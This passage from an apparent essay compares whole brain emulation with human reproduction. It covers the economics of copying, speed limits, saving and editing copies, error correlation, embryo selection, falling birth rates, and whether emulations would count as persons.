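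Having children is also an unfair comparison for most shortages. A country short of surgeons trains more medical students, who are already adults, so copying saves about seven years rather than 26. Copying has the greatest advantage when the need is sudden or when very few people can acquire the skill.

Copying would also change how employers train workers. In Hanson's scenario, employers want trainees to vary a lot and finished workers to vary little. An employer could start ten copies of one person on the same course with different teachers, see which one does best, and then copy only that one. Employers could also afford to train a single worker very thoroughly, because the cost would be spread across thousands of copies.

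The advantage shrinks if the skill changes quickly. A saved expert knows nothing that happened after the save, so a thousand copies of a tax lawyer would all need to learn next year's tax law. One could learn it and be copied to replace the others, but what the others had learned about their own clients would be lost.

Copies would be far more useful if they could pool what they learn, as AI models already do. Hinton explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) that thousands of identical models can each study different data and then average the changes to their connection strengths. In a 2025 lecture, summarised on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, he said that this makes them millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information.

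It is doubtful that copies of an emulation could merge what they learn by combining their synapses. The copies start with matching synapses, so a program could average them. But if 1,000 copies each learned a different fact, averaging would shrink each change to a thousandth of its size, probably too little for the merged emulation to recall the fact. Adding the changes at full size might scramble them, since different copies could have used the same synapses for different facts. AI training avoids this problem by averaging after every small step, with all the copies improving on the same measured goal. A brain's own learning rules have no such goal, and nobody yet has an emulation that learns well enough to test the idea.

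### Running faster or slower

Sotala calculates that a mind running just 10% faster than another gains more than a month of extra thinking time each year. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an emulation that runs ten thousand times as fast as a biological brain and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

A simulation has to take its steps in order, which limits its speed. If each step covers 0.1 milliseconds of brain activity, at N times real time all the chips must finish their arithmetic, exchange spikes and be ready for the next step within 100/N microseconds. The 2026 memo on brain emulation and AI safety assumes a machine of 20,000 H100s, on which the arithmetic alone takes about 11 microseconds per step.

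| Speed | Time for each step | How far light travels in that time | On the memo's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real time | 100 microseconds | 30 km | Possible |
| 5 times | 20 microseconds | 6 km | Possible, with 9 microseconds left for communication |
| 10 times | 10 microseconds | 3 km | Too short for the arithmetic |
| 100 times | 1 microsecond | 300 m | About one round trip on the network |
| 10,000 times | 0.01 microseconds | 3 m | Out of reach |

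The memo therefore puts the limit at about five times real time, assuming chips run at full speed. But the human-sized simulations people have run so far are slower than a brain.

Adding chips helps less and less. Amdahl's law, which Sotala uses to make this point, gives the speed-up from n times as many processors when only a fraction f of the work can be divided among them:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / n)

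Suppose communication takes 5 microseconds per step however many chips there are. A step then takes 16 microseconds, of which 11, or 69%, can be divided among more chips. Ten times as many chips would make the emulation only 2.6 times faster, or about 16 times real time, and each hour of its thought would cost almost four times as much. Even with unlimited chips, it could not exceed 20 times real time.

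Sending spikes in batches, as CerebroSim does, would ease the communication problem, but the arithmetic would still limit the memo's machine to nine times real time. Hanson assumes that the cost of running an emulation rises in proportion to its speed, up to about a million times human speed. Running that fast would need purpose-built hardware packed into a very small space, because light travels only 3 centimetres in the time available for each step.

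A fast mind also has to wait for processes that don't speed up with it. If a biologist's project takes six months of thinking and six months of waiting for cells to grow, thinking five times faster shortens only the first part, to 1.2 months, so the project takes 7.2 months instead of 12. Speed helps more in mathematics or programming, where there is less to wait for. Hanson estimates that emulations running a thousand times faster than people would also have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to talk naturally, because a signal's round trip over that distance would feel to them like a tenth of a second.

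Emulations could live more cheaply by taking turns on a shared machine. Ten could share one, each running for an hour and then waiting on a disk for nine. If every chip can read and write 5 gigabytes a second, swapping one emulation for another takes about half a minute. Each would live at a tenth of normal speed for about a tenth of the cost. Slowing the program down without sharing the machine saves little, because the chips still have to hold every synapse. Taking turns suits Hanson's retired emulations better than workers, because the retired no longer need to keep up with anyone.

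### Saving, restoring and outliving the body

To save an emulation, the operator pauses it between two steps and writes its state to storage. At a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing 2 petabytes costs $40,000 a month, less than it costs to run the emulation for an hour. Hanson expects that emulations could afford a save at least every five minutes of their own time. Keeping all 288 full saves from one day would cost $11.5 million a month, so an operator would keep only the latest ones or record only what had changed.

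After a crash, the emulation would lose only what had happened since the last save. But a save would also preserve any fault the emulation already had. If a slightly wrong learning rule had been distorting someone's personality for a year, every recent save would contain the damage, and going back to a healthy one would erase the year.

Hanson's scenario relies heavily on short-lived copies called spurs. An emulation starts the working day by making a copy of itself, which does one task, often in about an hour, and then ends or retires. Hanson estimates that this cuts costs by a factor of two or three. Anything the spur learned is lost, so spurs are better suited to checking a contract than to getting to know a client.

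An emulation on digital chips would be "immortal" in Hinton's sense, because its file could run on other hardware if its first machine were destroyed. What a brain has learned "dies with the hardware", a phrase of Hinton's quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024). A younger system can acquire that knowledge only by imitating an older one, and Hinton describes education as slow and painful.

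Immortality in this sense only means that the file can outlast any one machine. Somebody still has to store it, pay for it and keep it compatible with new computers, possibly for centuries. More backups protect against accidents but also give thieves more chances to steal a copy. Hanson expects most emulations to fear mind theft, because a thief could run a stolen copy to extract its secrets, enslave it or torture it.

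Whether an emulation is the same person as the original is the most important question for someone who hopes to survive by being emulated, but it hardly matters to an employer as long as the work is good. A related thought experiment involves a teletransporter that destroys a traveller and builds an exact replica elsewhere.

*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a survey of philosophers, 40.1% thought the traveller dies and 35.2% thought the traveller survives. McKenzie and colleagues put a similar question about emulation to 22 people who work on preserving bodies or brains for future revival, and 73% at least leaned towards calling it genuine revival, while 23% leaned against. People in that field are more likely than most to favour the idea, so the philosophers' near-even split is probably a better guide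 to how open the question is.

### Testing and editing copies

A researcher could start two copies of an emulation from the same saved state, change something in one and compare them. This would give a better control group than any trial on people or animals has, because a doctor who gives a patient a drug can't see how the same patient would have done without it. Running several unchanged copies would show how much they drift apart by chance.

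The simplest edits would imitate drugs, for example by making one type of receptor slightly more responsive throughout the brain. Sotala describes a mind testing many possible changes on thousands or even millions of copies, keeping the ones that help and deleting the rest. Such a mind could also remove the effects of boredom and fatigue.

The main obstacle to editing an emulation is that its builders may have copied the brain without knowing how it works. They would then have little idea which of its 170 trillion synapses to change. They could use trial and error, but a harmful side effect might take a simulated year to appear, and with a speed limit of five times real time, simulating a year would take at least ten weeks. Hanson assumes that emulations will be hard to reorganise and will allow only a limited set of tweaks.

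Some edits could also go wrong in ways the emulation would not want to correct. In Sotala's example, an emulation removes its grief for dead friends by making itself believe they are still alive, and afterwards sees no problem to fix. Unedited copies could judge the result, which is a good reason to keep some.

Sotala also suggests that digital minds might share skills as separate modules. This seems more realistic for AI designed to do so than for emulated brains. In a brain, a skill such as speaking French relies on synapses that also serve other purposes and that differ from person to person.

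### What reproduction offers that copying does not

Children differ from their parents and from each other. Two parents can produce about 70 trillion genetic combinations, even without counting the shuffling within chromosomes, and each child grows up in different circumstances. These differences are useful because people who think differently tend to make different mistakes.

If three inspectors each miss a dangerous crack 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only once in a thousand inspections. Three fresh copies of one inspector might all miss it nearly 10% of the time. For estimates, such as the cost of a bridge, statisticians can express the loss as an effective number of independent opinions:

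effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

n is the number of people and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.8 for copies, a thousand of them are worth only 1.25 independent opinions. A thousand ordinary people with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about ten. Both correlations are guesses, but the formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the benefit of adding people. Shared weaknesses are also a security risk, since a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the rest.

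Copies become less alike as they gain different experience, and an operator could add variety by scanning more people. Hanson expects the 1,000 most productive originals to earn most of the wages, which would leave some variety, though those 1,000 might resemble one another. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) asks why employers would not mostly copy "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". That might suit routine work, but a research field made up of people who never argue with their employer would probably miss a great deal.

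Copies may also become set in their ways. Hanson expects brains to grow less flexible as they adapt to particular circumstances. He thinks that after a few centuries of their own experience, emulations could no longer compete with younger ones. This is untested, because nobody has lived that long. An operator could restore an earlier save, but it would lack everything learned since. Having children adds people with no old habits or reputations to defend, and a society of copies would need another source of such newcomers.

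Most parents have children to raise a new person, not to fill jobs, and a copy of an existing adult is no substitute for that.

### Choosing among embryos

Reproduction may improve too. Parents who use IVF can have several embryos, test a few cells from each and implant the one whose genes predict the highest score on some trait. For IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15 points, the average gain over a random choice is roughly

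gain = k × 15 × √(R² / 2)

R² is the share of the differences in people's scores that the genetic prediction explains. Dividing by two accounts for siblings differing less than strangers do. k is how far the best of a group lies above the group's average, which is 1.54 for ten embryos.

In a paper announced in MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but not drastic effects over 50 years. They calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points, which in this formula requires a prediction that explains half the differences in IQ. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* used a prediction that explains 33% of them and got an upper bound of about 9 points.

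Companies now sell such predictions, but good evidence about their accuracy is hard to find. According to a reader's comment in the magazine Aporia, the calculator from one company, Herasight, gives a gain of about 7 points for the best of ten embryos. By the formula, that corresponds to a prediction that explains 18% of the differences. The 7-point figure assumes that the chosen embryo implants, and many couples never get ten embryos. Seven points would move an average child from the 50th percentile to about the 68th. Choosing from 20 embryos instead of ten would raise the gain by only a fifth.

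A much stronger version would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm and repeat the selection over several generations in the laboratory. *Iterated embryo selection* describes possible gains of several standard deviations and identifies making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells as the main technical obstacle.

Even then, a selected child would need about two decades to grow up, whereas an emulator could copy one of the most capable adults alive. But embryo selection already works to some degree, adds little to the cost of raising a person and produces somebody new. It raises its own ethical objections, including the pressure it could put on parents and the risk of accidentally selecting for harmful traits.

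### Falling birth rates

Reproduction can supply new minds only if people have children. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports, from a paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, that world fertility has fallen below the level that keeps a population stable. Pethokoukis quotes them as saying that, as far as anyone can tell, this has never happened before, even during wars or pandemics. The economists expect the population to peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the UN does. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80% probability that the population will peak this century, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

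Hanson argues that this would nearly stop innovation, because the rate of new ideas is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. In Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he supposes that the economy doubles every D years until it peaks and then halves every H years. All the output of the endless decline then equals what continued growth would have produced in

T = D × log₂(1 + H / D)

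years. With D at 23.9 and H at 60, T is 43 years. If the peak is 30 years away, the world can expect only about 73 more years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace. An average of 1.48 children per woman would give that halving time.

The estimate depends on fertility staying low and on innovation rising and falling with the size of the economy. A reader argued in reply to Hanson that better support for innovators could matter more than their number. Hanson thinks large payments to parents would raise birth rates, but in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* on Overcoming Bias, he doubts that elites would accept the cultural changes involved.

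Hanson allows that machines could replace the missing people if human-level AI becomes cheap enough in time. Emulations could in principle be those machines, but they probably won't be. The more optimistic forecasts put the first human emulation only shortly before the population peak, and other AI already does much mental work for far less. At November's chip prices, a government short of workers would also get many more by paying parents than by paying for emulations, if the payments to parents worked.

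### If an emulation is a person

Most of the advantages above assume that an operator is allowed to treat an emulation as software, so they change if the law treats it as a person.

| Practice | If the emulation is property | If it is a person |
|---|---|---|
| Making 1,000 copies | The owner needs only chips | Each copy may be owed wages and continued running |
| Pausing it | Saves money | Resembles sedating someone, and needs consent |
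| Deleting it after a task | Frees the chips | Resembles killing |
| Restoring an old save | Repairs a fault | Erases part of someone's life |
| Making it work without pay | Ordinary use of a machine | Slavery |
| Trying out edits | Ordinary testing | A medical experiment |

Consent would solve some of these problems. A woman could agree to be copied for a day's work, and her copy would wake up remembering that she had agreed. But the copy might change its mind about being deleted before the day ended. Hanson expects emulations to think of deletion as choosing not to remember an afternoon rather than as dying, and employers would presumably select people who feel that way. McKenzie and colleagues report that supporters of emulation disagree about this. Some believe that each copy immediately becomes a separate person, so deleting it is a death, while others think that deleting a copy can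 be acceptable if the memories survive.

Hanson also argues that slavery would bring owners little profit, because competition would push wages down almost to the cost of hardware, which an owner has to pay anyway. That reasoning applies only after emulations have become cheap and plentiful, and an owner with motives other than profit might still enslave a copy.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that applying current human norms to digital minds would not always be appropriate. For example, keeping a person unconscious for a year takes a year of their life, but a paused emulation loses only its place in other people's lives, so a law might allow pauses if restarting is guaranteed. Voting rules would be harder to adapt, because if every copy had a vote, a rich candidate could win an election by making enough copies.

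Large numbers of emulations would raise moral questions as well as political ones. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers mass-produced minds with stronger claims to resources than any human has. Such minds might turn resources into well-being much more efficiently than people do (Mathers and Arb, 2022, *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*). At today's prices, however, an emulation would be less efficient than a person, because it would use the resources of thousands of people to support one life.

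Tyler asks who would buy a toilet-cleaning robot that wants to emigrate to Australia and become a television star. A business that wants obedient labour has good reason to choose AI that nobody regards as a person. But people who hope to survive as emulations need the law to recognise them as people, because otherwise whoever owns the computer could edit, copy or delete them.

The question of status would arise before the first successful emulation. Early versions might have seizures, delirium or constant pain and be unable to tell anyone. Sandberg has proposed assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the brain it copies, and treating it accordingly, so an emulated mouse would get the protections of a laboratory mouse. He also points out that builders could completely block the output of an emulation's pain system, which no drug can do without side effects. This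 would reduce the risk of pain, but it would not prevent fear or confusion, and it would make the model a less faithful test of whether the emulation works.
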